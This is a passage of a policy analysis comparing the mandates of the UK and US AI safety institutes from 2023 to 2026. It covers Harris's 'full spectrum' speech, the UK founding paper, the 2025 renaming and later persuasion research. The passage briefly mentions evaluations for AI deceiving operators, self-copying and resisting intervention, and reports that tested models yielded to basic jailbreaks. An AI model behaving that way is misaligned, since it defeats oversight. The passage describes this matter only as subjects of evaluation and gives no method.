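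Harris weakened this defence the next day when she said, in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters* (Harris, 2023), that people should define existential threats by whom they may harm as well as by what they are. That is a claim about the word "existential", so the objection does apply to it. She did not need it, because her case for a broad definition of safety is just as strong if "existential" keeps its usual meaning.

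The British government had already accepted a definition of AI safety broad enough to cover all four of Harris's cases, but the summit's organisers had left discrimination and misinformation to other forums. Harris did not answer their argument for doing so. To answer it, she would have had to show that those forums were failing or that the summit could add to their work.

Neither side could settle the matter by appealing to what "safety" had always meant. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) compared the term's use in AI with its use in safety science, the discipline behind safety standards for cars and industrial equipment. In safety science, the term usually means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. By this standard, both systemic injustice and the long-term existential risk that some researchers treat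 as the core of safety are later additions to the concept. Of Harris's cases, the lost healthcare plan is perhaps the closest to the older meaning, since a man without treatment may become seriously ill.

Fearnley and Habli thought the wider meaning of "safety" encouraged people to consider how different risks interact, but had contributed to disputes between researchers. They quoted John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complaining about the Bletchley Declaration that safety now covered "pretty much all values under the sun".

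### What "full spectrum" asks of a government

Harris's phrase could mean that all these harms are equally large, that they deserve equal attention from government, or that one institution should handle them all. The speech supports the first reading least. She never compared the harms by likelihood or number of victims, and she did not suggest that one man's health insurance mattered as much as the survival of humanity.

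She came closer to calling for equal attention to both kinds of harm. In a note, her office objected to an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats and said that governments must address "both categories of harm". A government can do this without splitting its money evenly. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a definition much like Harris's, under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, and argues for judging each effort on its merits. A government that did so could still spend more on preventing an unlikely but enormous catastrophe than on a common but minor harm, and it could fund a cheap way to prevent wrongful arrests before an unpromising project to guard against biological weapons.

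The case against a single institution is stronger. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Albergotti (2024) compared having one to making America's workplace safety agency also responsible for discrimination, retraining, product safety and carbon emissions. He argued that no single body could handle every effect of AI, and that people trying to prevent biological attacks should not also decide whether image generators show enough ethnic diversity.

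This argument is about how governments should organise their work, and Harris had not proposed one body for everything. It is a partly valid objection to the American institute, whose mandate Albergotti described as running from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. But a tester who already has access to a chatbot can check whether it is biased as well as whether it helps with cyberattacks, provided the institute employs people who know how to do both.

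### The institute and the other announcements

Harris said the institute would create "rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". She did not say which harms the standards would cover, nor did she ask the institute to deal with the full spectrum of risk. In a fact sheet that day, the White House did assign the institute work on algorithmic discrimination, but Harris did not mention this assignment in the speech. Much of her agenda on present harms depended on measures other than the institute.

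One was a set of draft rules on the US government's own use of AI, which the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, published for comment that day. The White House said they would apply where AI affected people's rights or safety, in areas such as health, education, employment, federal benefits, policing and immigration. Federal agencies would have to:

- assess the impact of their AI systems
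- monitor and reduce the risks
- train the people who operate the systems
- notify and consult the public
- give people a way to appeal against harm

These rules fit Harris's cases much better than a laboratory test would. A wrongly rejected claimant, for example, needs someone who can reverse the decision, and an evaluation of the underlying model cannot provide that. But the rules were still a draft and covered only the federal government.

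Harris also announced that ten foundations had together committed more than $200 million. They included the Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations. According to the White House, the money would support work on democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, the transparency and accountability of AI, and international rules. The foundations would also form a network to coordinate further grants.

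The pledge was at least 20 times the $10 million that Congress later allowed for setting up the institute. But the money was private, and the foundations would decide how to spend it. They could fund research and campaigns but had no power to make an insurer correct its software.

Several smaller initiatives also addressed existing harms. The White House planned an online competition to build AI that could detect fraudulent phone calls, including ones that use cloned voices to deceive older people. It called for international standards to help the public identify both genuine government material and AI-generated content. It also intended to work with the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 38 countries, on a pledge to respect people's rights when governments buy or use AI. Separately, it announced that 30 countries had joined an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

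The measures announced that week, including those in Biden's executive order, left gaps in all four cases:

| Harris's case | Closest measure | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Lost healthcare plan | Draft rules on AI in federal health and benefits work | Decisions by private insurers |
| Threats with fake explicit images | Guidance planned under the executive order on preventing such images | Any new right for the victim to sue |
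| Wrongful imprisonment | Draft rules on AI in federal law enforcement | State and city police |
| False information | Labelling and authentication of content | Any duty on companies to label what their models produce |

Harris called AI companies' voluntary commitments "an initial step" and said that some technology companies put profit first when governments do not regulate them. She asked Congress to pass legislation on AI safety and privacy, and pointed out that existing laws, such as those on consumer protection, already applied to AI companies.

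### The reception

The British government avoided a public argument. At Downing Street that evening, Sunak told Harris her speech was "incredibly significant". LBC's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’* (2023) quoted a Downing Street source who was pleased that so many people in Britain were talking about AI.

Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, disputed that the meeting had neglected near-term risks. He told reporters that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown", because companies were already training models in some cases 50 times more powerful than current ones. This was a fair response to anyone who thought frontier risks were decades away, but it did not address Harris's point about people already harmed by older, simpler systems.

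In *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London* (2023), from Sara Jacobs's office, Harris's congressional supporters Jacobs and Markey praised her for adopting the inclusive definition they had requested the day before. On 10 November the Tech Oversight Project (2023), which campaigns on technology policy, thanked her in a letter with allies including Access Now, Public Citizen and the American Federation of Teachers. They added recent examples of false information, including a fake recording of Keir Starmer, then Britain's opposition leader. They also welcomed the institute as a step towards "a people-first regulatory environment", although it had no power to regulate.

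Some people concerned with catastrophic risk objected to the broad definition, though their comments to Albergotti in March 2024 were about the general trend, not Harris specifically. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction from AI, wanted one name for preventing AI from killing everyone and another for making banks' AI lend fairly. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, preferred to name each concern precisely. Separate names would make it easier to see which problem an institute was working on.

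Yudkowsky also guessed that people working on AI bias were broadening the term to stop efforts to prevent extinction. This describes Harris's actions poorly, since she had called catastrophic threats profound and praised an order that required companies to report their safety tests.

Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, defended the broad definition in the same article. She said that the British institute had tried to narrow AI safety to technical questions about future systems, while Harris had made clear in her speech that the American approach was broader. Nelson's examples were young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the algorithmic surveillance of workers. Harris had not used any of these examples. Nelson treated the speech as a statement of American policy on AI safety in general, and it was broad enough to support that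 interpretation.

The hostile coverage was partly about Harris herself. The Spectator Australia called the speech "waffle" and argued that human beings already cancel insurance by mistake, imprison the wrong people and spread lies. AI can make such harms more common or harder to detect, even though people already cause them without it. At Bletchley, Harris accepted that disinformation was not new but said that AI could make it much harder to recognise. The Republican National Committee circulated clips of the speech (Washington Examiner, 2023).

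The Spectator Australia also predicted that AI would divide people along party lines, with the technology-minded right worrying about extinction and politicians like Harris worrying about bias. Someone who attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisers in March 2024 warned Albergotti that if "safety" included disputes over what AI systems should be allowed to say, conservatives might come to see all of it as "woke AI", including the work on biological weapons.

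## The founding mandate of the British institute

Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October 2023, six days before the United States announced its own. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said at the Royal Society that the British institute would test new types of AI and explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all". This remit was broader than that of the summit where he would launch the institute the following week, which was to concentrate on misuse and loss of control.

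### Sunak's reasons

Ministers published three papers on AI risk to accompany the speech, including the discussion paper on frontier AI. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the other two were a report on the security risks of generative AI up to 2025, which drew on intelligence assessments, and a set of scenarios up to 2030 from the Government Office for Science. Sunak called the publication "highly unusual". He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that criminals could exploit it for cyberattacks, fraud or child sexual abuse. He also quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in full.

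He began his case for a public tester by saying that the companies were the only ones testing the safety of AI, and that even they did not always understand what their models might become capable of. They were also competing to build the best models quickest. He argued that Britain should therefore not rely on them "marking their own homework", a phrase the Taskforce had used in September.

The claim that nobody else was testing AI was an exaggeration. ARC Evals, one of the Taskforce's partners, had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release. A week later ministers gave a more accurate account in the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. The paper said that a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, mostly inside the leading companies, and that outsiders could not verify the results. This is a good argument for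 independent testing, but a university or charity could also be independent.

Sunak argued for using a government because he thought only governments could properly assess risks to national security. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to Baroness Stowell's committee, gave two reasons: such tests require very sensitive knowledge, and they "could have legal ramifications for private actors". She gave no example, but a charity might be unable to judge whether a chatbot's instructions for a nerve agent would work, and might break the law by trying to find out.

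This argument strongly supports government work on weapons but only weakly supports work on bias, because researchers outside government can compare how a chatbot treats male and female job applicants without access to any secrets. If the institute was to explore "all the risks", its work on bias needed a different justification. The best available one is that a public tester that already has access to an unreleased model can run both kinds of test on it.

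The institute was also Sunak's alternative to early legislation, which he thought could stifle innovation. He expected leadership in safe AI to attract jobs and investment to Britain. In the founding paper, ministers predicted that the institute's testing would lead to wider adoption of advanced AI, which had been the aim of the original April plan.

Reactions to the speech echoed that summer's dispute. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that experts still saw too much focus on speculative catastrophe and too little on existing harm. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy responds to Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Natasha McCarthy welcomed the institute but said that "the real short-term risks that AI already poses" also needed managing. Sunak had promised that the institute would look at some of these risks but had not said how much time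 it would spend on them.

### The launch and the conversion of the Taskforce

The UK government launched the institute on 2 November, the second day of the summit. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised that it would test new frontier models before and after their release. Britain had already agreed to work with the American institute and with Singapore, whose Infocomm Media Development Authority would help develop tools for evaluating frontier models.

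The press release included supportive statements from the heads or senior executives of seven AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted independent evaluations "across the spectrum of risks". Nick Clegg of Meta mentioned the current challenges of AI and "potential risks from technology that does not yet exist". The companies could easily praise the institute because it had no power to compel them to do anything. The German government was more reserved and said it was "interestedly taking notice".

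The new institute was essentially the Taskforce with only one of its three missions, AI safety research and evaluations. The other two, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities, stayed in DSIT as "policy functions". Hogarth remained chair, the Taskforce's advisory board now advised the institute, and the Taskforce's research team became the institute's "initial core". The government would soon begin looking for a chief executive.

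Splitting the missions removed a conflict of interest within the institute, since a body that promotes chatbots in public services has a reason to want them to pass its tests. The split probably also had a drawback. Officials who introduce AI into public services see what happens when it makes a mistake about a particular patient or claimant, and the testers would now have to learn about such cases from colleagues elsewhere.

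Ministers wrote that the Taskforce's "overarching objective" had been to enable the safe and reliable development and deployment of advanced AI. This is a fair description of what the Taskforce was doing by October, but not of the April plan, and it made the change look smaller than it was.

The funding promise was less firm than it appeared at the launch. In the press release, ministers said Sunak was committing to invest in the institute's work for the rest of the decade. In the founding paper, they promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year over that period, but only if the institute could demonstrate "the continued requirement for that level of public funds". They did not give the amount. The condition let the Treasury reduce the funding without formally breaking the promise, and a later government could set a different budget anyway.

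The institute also received priority access to the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network of computers for researchers. The network would include Isambard-AI in Bristol and a new machine called Dawn in Cambridge. Ministers expected it to increase Britain's public computing capacity for AI thirtyfold. The institute needed these machines more for its planned research than for its evaluations, since some of that research would involve training and modifying models.

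Ministers wanted an "interdisciplinary team", which at least partly answered Baroness Harding's complaint that Hogarth was building a single-discipline body. They also said the institute would work with organisations in government, universities, civil society and the private sector to avoid duplicating their efforts. Donelan's letter of the same day contains almost the same sentence, but mentions only government and the private sector. The difference had no legal effect, but it suggests that universities and civil society were added to the text late, or at least were easy to leave out.

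### The mission to minimise surprise

Donelan presented the founding paper to Parliament as a command paper, a government document that informs Parliament but does not make law. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". In the press release, which Markson quoted, the government wrote "prevent" instead of "minimise". The founding paper's wording is more realistic, since no tester can foresee everything a new model will do.

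In her foreword Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". She thought the progress of AI had caught people unprepared, as the Soviet launch of the first artificial satellite had caught the United States in 1957. She wanted the institute to move the discussion from philosophy and speculation towards science. But she also quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, as saying it was sometimes worthwhile "to take science fiction seriously".

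Minimising surprise is a different aim from minimising harm, because a government can know about a harm and still do nothing to stop it. The institute's role resembles that of a weather service, which can't prevent a storm but can give people time to prepare. Ministers similarly said that evaluations could serve as an "early warning system" for some of the most concerning risks.

This aim favours new dangers over familiar ones. If a model unexpectedly becomes good at finding weaknesses in software and the institute warns ministers in time, it has clearly done its job. Another demonstration that recruitment software can discriminate would surprise few specialists, even if it helped the people affected. However, Donelan wrote in the foreword that some risks were already harming people and that advances at the frontier made them worse. On this view, the institute could study an old harm because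 a new model might increase it.

### Three functions and four evaluation priorities

The institute was initially to have three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, carrying out foundational research on AI safety, and helping governments, companies, researchers and the public exchange information. Ministers said that early evaluations would "likely" cover four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, or how much a system could help someone to commit cybercrime, misuse biology or chemistry, run a large disinformation campaign or acquire weapons
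- societal impacts, including psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, and damage to democracy and trust in institutions
- system safety and security, including how well safeguards withstand determined attackers
- loss of control, including a system's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene

The government did not rank these areas and expected the list to grow. Under loss of control, it also mentioned tracking how far people could use AI to build more powerful AI, which might lead to rapid advances.

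Persuasion comes under both dual-use capabilities and societal impacts. The difference seems to be whether someone deliberately uses the system to deceive people or the system manipulates them in ordinary use. One experiment on how well a chatbot changes people's minds could provide evidence on both. The institute could therefore do a lot of work under the heading of societal impacts without testing for discrimination.

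The areas also require different methods. An expert can ask an unreleased model for help with a dangerous pathogen and judge whether the answer would be useful. Discrimination may become visible only once employers or landlords use the model on real people. Ministers therefore wanted evaluations of societal impacts both before and after deployment, based partly on usage data and incident reports. Companies hold most of the usage data, so this work would depend on their cooperation for as long as people used the model.

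Under a general rule in the founding paper, the institute was to concentrate its research on problems that universities and companies could not or did not take on. This rule probably worked against research on societal impacts. Ministers named several organisations whose existing work on societal impacts the institute could build on, including the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, but they argued that only governments could run the national security tests. An official who applied the rule conscientiously would therefore tend to put pathogen risks ahead of chatbot bias, even though both were on the institute's list.

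In the foreword, Donelan warned that AI could change labour markets faster than any earlier technology and could concentrate "unaccountable power into the hands of a few", but neither concern appears among the four areas. The trade unions and campaigners who had written to Sunak three days earlier had similar worries. The institute could have taken up these subjects later under its broad definition of harm, but it had no instruction to start with them.

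The examples of research projects give the social side more room. They include:

- ways to find bias in training data
- methods for letting more people contribute to important decisions about AI development
- evaluations of effects on society that are spread out and hard to measure
- ways to stop personalised assistants from showing people only views they already hold

Other examples of projects that the institute "may pursue" are more technical. They include studying the effects of training models on text from other AI systems, looking for ways to release open models responsibly, and investigating why evaluators sometimes underestimate a system.

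The third function was a response to what ministers called "large insight gaps" between companies, governments, academics and the public. Competition law and the protection of trade secrets can prevent companies from sharing information with one another, so the institute might act as a trusted intermediary. It might also help set up a way for academics and the public to report harms caused by AI systems already in use, which was the closest the founding paper came to giving ordinary people a contact for complaints about AI.

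### Which systems and harms the institute covered

The UK government set much tighter limits on which systems the institute would cover than on which harms. The institute would focus on "the most advanced current AI capabilities and any future developments". Ministers acknowledged that "advanced AI" and "frontier AI" were contested terms, and planned to define them more clearly before publishing their response to the white paper consultation. In the meantime, they used both terms to mean the cutting edge of the technology. The institute could examine open-source models as well as those that companies kept under their own control.

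The institute's definition of AI safety, much the same as the one ministers had used for the summit, excludes almost nothing. It covers physical, psychological, social and economic harm, and ministers added that the list was incomplete.

The institute could also examine a narrow system with "high potential for harm". Ministers did not explain how high the potential had to be, but they wrote that the institute's scope matched that of the summit. The UK government's introduction to the summit had included narrow systems only "in a small number of cases" and required them to be "very specific". The clause is therefore more likely to be mainly for systems such as the drug-discovery program that proposed chemical weapons. A broader reading would also cover facial recognition that can send an innocent man to prison.

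The institute's scope resembled the summit's only in the types of system it covered. The summit's organisers had left discrimination to other forums, while the institute's list of early evaluations included it. The institute's mandate therefore covered a general chatbot that ranked job applicants unfairly, but probably not the specialised software of Good AI Recruitment Limited, the white paper's fictional firm.

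There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. Many companies may build products on the same foundation model, so testers who find a bias in it can warn all of them at once. The institute also had a small staff, and existing regulators were responsible for recruitment software. But the best-documented harms in 2023 often came from older and simpler systems. The broad definition of harm made no practical difference for those harms, because the institute was not supposed to examine the systems that caused them.

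### The limits of its authority

The institute would advise on policy and supply technical tools, but others would decide whether to change the law. Ministers stated that it "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a decision to release one, and its evaluations would not give models a pass or fail.

The main reason for refusing to issue certificates was technical, since ministers accepted that evaluations might never reveal all of a system's abilities or prove that its safeguards worked. A certificate would probably also have exposed the government to blame if a certified model later caused harm, although ministers did not give this as a reason.

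Sunak's public promises were harder to reconcile with this position. On 26 October he had described his ultimate goal as international cooperation "to ensure AI systems are safe before they are released". The institute could neither call a system safe nor delay its release, so it could contribute to that goal but not achieve it. Someone else had to act on its results, and in Britain no regulator had general responsibility for foundation models.

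The government's descriptions of its access to models also varied. In his October speech, Sunak said that the companies "have already trusted the UK with privileged access". In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) welcomed their agreement on 2 November to deepen that access. In the founding paper, published the same day, ministers wrote only that they would "seek" for the institute the access that companies had promised the Taskforce. A week later, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they welcomed commitments companies had made at the summit to allow testing of their frontier models before deployment. This last description is the firmest about the institute's access, but it mentions no deadline, required depth of access or penalty for a company that withdraws its commitment.

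Companies were also not obliged to follow the institute's advice after a test. The government was still "developing processes" by which they would respond to the institute's findings and act on risks that governments identified. The institute could tell ministers or other countries about a problem, but it would share results only "as appropriate". It is reasonable to keep some findings secret, since a detailed report on how to bypass a model's safeguards would help attackers. But the wording also allowed the institute to withhold embarrassing results from the public, even though ministers had promised "publicly accountable evaluations".

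### The November and January texts

The UK government's founding paper sets out the same mandate in its printed version of November 2023 and its web version, updated on 17 January 2024. The main difference is in the introduction, where one possible misuse of AI is to "develop chemical weapons" in the printed version and to "help develop" them in the web version. The web wording is a more modest claim about what AI could contribute, and is more consistent with the October discussion paper. The other changes are stylistic, such as "£100 million" for "£100m".

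Ministers did not revise the mandate after the summit. The update log on the UK government's *AI Safety Institute* (2023) page lists a later change, in January, but describes it only as "AI Safety Institute page added".

The British definition of AI safety closely resembles Harris's, but the British government had settled its text, including the evaluations for bias and discrimination, before she made her argument in public. Each page of the print file carries a production stamp of 13:00 on 1 November, and *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) records that she began speaking at 1:43 that afternoon. British officials may have known what she planned to say, but they had also published much the same definition in September.

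### Five cases under the two mandates

At Bletchley Sunak said that he and Harris had both decided to set up institutes able to test "the most advanced frontier models". Raimondo described the American institute in similar terms, and Sandle and Shepardson (2023) reported in *US to launch its own AI safety institute* that it would evaluate the known and emerging risks of frontier models. The American institute's mandate was broader than these descriptions, which nearly matched the British one. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) also gave it work on algorithmic discrimination, privacy and the labelling of content, without limiting it to advanced models.

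Harris's four cases, and a fifth in which a chatbot helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, can be used to test how much this difference matters. Neither government applied its mandate to these examples, so the answers below are inferences from the founding documents.

| Case | British: system covered? | British: harm covered? | American: system covered? | American: harm covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
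| Lost healthcare plan | Probably not | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Threats with fake explicit images | Uncertain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrongful imprisonment | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False information | Yes, if an advanced model produces it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help with a pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The algorithm that causes an older man to lose his healthcare plan is probably a narrow system, so the British institute could have examined it only if officials had decided that its potential for harm was high enough. A similar British case might involve a program that wrongly flags someone for benefit fraud, a problem Sunak mentioned among the public-sector uses of AI. This harm clearly fits the definition of AI safety, but it may not fit any of the four evaluation priorities, because a simple error need not involve bias or discrimination. If a general chatbot had made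 the decision, the institute could have tested how often it made such mistakes and told the responsible regulator.

The American institute was supposed to put NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into practice, and the framework applies to any kind of AI. The institute could therefore have developed accuracy tests for insurers' software, or technical guidance for a regulator if that software discriminated against older people. An insurer could have ignored such guidance unless a regulator turned it into a rule.

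The abusive partner's fake photographs are a harder case for the British mandate. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023) treated the image generator DALL·E 3 as a narrow system and left it out of the discussion. An image generator might still fall within the mandate because of its potential for harm, and a general model that can also produce pictures would fit more easily. The harm from the photographs is psychological and social, and the institute's priorities included privacy. Its testers could have tried to make the system produce explicit images of a real person despite its safeguards. However, an abuser might remove the safeguards from an openly released model.

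The American institute was more directly connected to this problem. The Department of Commerce had said the institute would support the department's work under Biden's executive order, which included guidance on preventing the creation of intimate images of real people without their consent. The institute was also to help with standards for watermarking and authentication. A watermark can help a woman show that a picture is fake, but her partner can still use the picture to humiliate her. Guidance that leads companies to block such images would help her more.

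The mandates differ most clearly in the case of the wrongly imprisoned father. Facial recognition is narrow AI, so the British institute would probably have left it to others, even though discrimination was among its priorities. The White House wanted the American institute to help regulators identify and reduce "harmful algorithmic discrimination" in general. Its staff could have written a method for comparing a system's error rates across racial groups. Police forces would still have decided whether to use the system, and prosecutors would have decided how much weight to give a match.

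Both institutes could have worked on false information. In the British institute's testing, it fell under both dual-use capabilities and societal impacts. Testers could have measured how persuasive a new model's articles were, or how easily someone could use the model to run a disinformation campaign. An older model that produced false articles might no longer have counted as advanced. The American institute's founding documents put more emphasis on helping people identify AI-generated content. Neither approach could remove a false story that was already circulating, and watermarks have little effect on a propagandist who chooses a model that does not add them.

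The pathogen case is the easiest, because the system and the harm are central to both mandates. The British institute could have assembled biologists and national security experts, tested the chatbot before release if the company agreed, and warned the company and ministers about the results. The American institute could have done much the same under its task of evaluating "dangerous capabilities". It had one further source of influence, because companies would have to give another part of the Commerce Department the results of tests based on NIST's guidance. Neither institute could have stopped a company from releasing the chatbot after a bad result.

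The American mandate was broader than the British one mainly in its coverage of narrow systems, such as facial recognition. That coverage did not always give the American institute more power to help, since its main contribution on facial recognition would have been a document for a regulator to consider. The British mandate described its institute's own testing in more detail. The institute could run tests itself, but it needed a company's permission to see an unreleased model.

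Testing also suits the pathogen case better than Harris's four because a warning before release can prevent an attack, whereas in her examples the harm has already happened. An evaluation might provide evidence for the victims' complaints, but neither institute could hear those complaints, reverse a decision or award compensation.

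## The British mandate from 2024 to 2026

The founding paper gave the British institute four areas to test but did not rank them, so its staff had to decide how much attention each one received. The institute, known as AISI under both its original and its present name, began with a small team. In the UK government's progress report of 5 February 2024, Hogarth counted 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The team had begun pre-release testing of leading companies' models.

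### The four areas in practice

AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published four days later, listed the institute's test areas as misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. These were the founding priorities under slightly different names, but some had become narrower. Misuse now meant help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, and no longer included disinformation campaigns. Societal impacts now covered how AI systems affect the people who interact with them and what tasks people use them for. The new description did not mention discrimination, privacy or democracy.

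The institute said it could not test every released model. It chose models by their estimated risk, based on factors such as training compute and how many people were likely to have access. It started with risks that were "significant and plausible" and for which it had experts or could find partners. Choosing risks this way favoured the areas in which Hogarth had already recruited.

Even so, the institute had done some work on discrimination. For the Bletchley summit, its researchers invented profiles of teenagers with various interests and personalities, and had a chatbot recommend careers to them as a friend might. They changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13%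 of the time and historian 74%. The researchers tested career advice because bad advice could reduce someone's earnings. They also repeated an earlier study of image generators with newer models and found that the stereotypes persisted.

The founding paper had promised this kind of test. But the institute planned to focus next on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. It was therefore moving away from bias a year before ministers announced the change.

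A change of staff may have contributed. The Taskforce had recruited Chowdhury, who had a background in the ethics of machine learning, to evaluate societal impacts. She left her post as a research director, partly to concentrate on other projects. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience who studies how people think and learn, took over the societal impacts work.

The institute published its first full set of test results on 20 May 2024. According to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), it now had more than 30 technical researchers, who had tested five publicly available models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, autonomy and the strength of safeguards. The results did not cover societal impacts. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that the institute identified the models only by colour, so readers could not tell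 which company had made each one.

Longterm Wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute renamed to AI Security Institute* reproduces the main findings:

- Several models answered more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training.
- Several solved simple cybersecurity problems meant for school pupils but struggled with those for university students.
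- Two completed short tasks as agents (systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves), such as simple software engineering, but none managed more complex ones.
- All were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

Ministers and the public saw results on three of the institute's four founding priorities but none on the fourth, societal impacts. This does not prove that the institute was neglecting the subject. An automated program can grade hundreds of chemistry answers quickly, but a study of how a chatbot affects people needs volunteers and ethical approval, and the institute was still setting up its procedures for such research.

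In the same month the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the whole approach, arguing in *Safety first?* that AISI's tests were failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems were safe. It wanted AISI to work with the regulators of particular sectors and test systems in the settings where people use them, using legal powers instead of relying on voluntary access. Such tests would have suited the founding paper's aims on societal impacts.

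Hogarth partly accepted the point about settings. He wrote in May that many risks would come from how people deploy a model rather than from the model itself, and announced a programme to make society more resilient. The institute then paid outsiders to do much of this work. It offered grants of up to £200,000 in October 2024 and announced 20 recipients the following April.

By its first anniversary the institute had evaluated 16 models. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, the institute still listed "the impacts on society" among its sets of tests but said it focused particularly on "the gravest of risks". The progress reports do not give the number of researchers in each of the four areas, so readers cannot calculate how much effort each received. The published results suggest that weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy and safeguards received most of it.

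### The renaming of February 2025

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained the decision ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

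He wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said his department was dealing with those issues in other ways, such as its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias. He also set up a criminal misuse team in the institute to do research with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models, wherever they came from.

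Much of the mandate stayed the same. The institute would continue to work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Kyle kept loss of control within its remit, citing the warning in the international scientific report led by Bengio that AI models might become dangerous even if nobody misused them.

| Founding priority, 2023 | Name in February 2024 | Position after February 2025 |
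|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Misuse | Kept, with fraud and child sexual abuse now named |
| Societal impacts | Societal impacts | Bias dropped; some research continued as "societal resilience" and "human influence" |
| System safety and security | Safeguards | Kept |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems | Kept |

Excluding bias narrowed the mandate, because the founding paper had listed both biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Excluding freedom of speech changed little, since it had never been a founding priority. Kyle did not explain why he mentioned bias and freedom of speech together. He may have wanted to keep the institute out of disputes about what chatbots may say, which had made "bias" a politically charged word.

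Kyle mainly argued that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. He also said, without giving evidence, that people expected an organisation of this kind to concentrate on such risks. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that the change would help Britain to "unleash AI and grow the economy".

A stronger argument is that the institute had limited staff and that, under its founding paper, it was supposed to concentrate on problems that universities and companies could not or did not take on. Weapons tests fit that rule better than bias tests do, and Kyle applied the rule more strictly than his predecessors had.

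Critics feared that the bias work would disappear. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The programmes Kyle mentioned did not fully replace what the institute could have done. The institute had access to some models before release, so it could have warned their developers early about discrimination. Kyle did not say that anyone else in his department would have such access. The career-advice experiment had also shown that a bias test can be simple.

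The government was inconsistent about how much had changed. The Independent reported Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change", even though his department had just said that it would not focus on bias. Hogarth insisted in Fortune that the focus "from the start has been on security", which fairly describes most of the published tests. But in September 2023 he had told the House of Lords that starting with national security was only a matter of sequence. Baroness Harding doubted this at the time, and she turned out to be right about bias.

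The institute still worked on present harms after the change. Fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse became more prominent in its work as bias disappeared. It published its approach to child sexual abuse material in December 2025, and in 2026 it developed a way to measure how much chatbots help with fraud and cybercrime. Now that it had a criminal misuse team, its remit was perhaps closer to covering one of Harris's four cases, the woman threatened with fake explicit photographs, though it was further than before from covering the father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

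### The persuasion study

AISI's *Blog* shows what remained of the work on societal impacts. By October 2026 it had five posts labelled "Human Influence", four of them published after the renaming. They cover whether people want AI to seem human, and whether chatbots misinform voters, how chatbots persuade people, why they flatter users, and whether they admit to being AI when asked. Thirteen posts are labelled "Red Team". The comparison is rough because many posts have no label and the amount of work behind each post varies widely. No post's title or summary mentions bias or discrimination.

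In December 2025 the institute and several universities published a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*, which tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants (AISI, *How do AI models persuade?*). The next study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), was first released in June 2026. It compared AI with skilled people and analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The institute funded the study, five of its eight authors worked there, and Summerfield supervised it.

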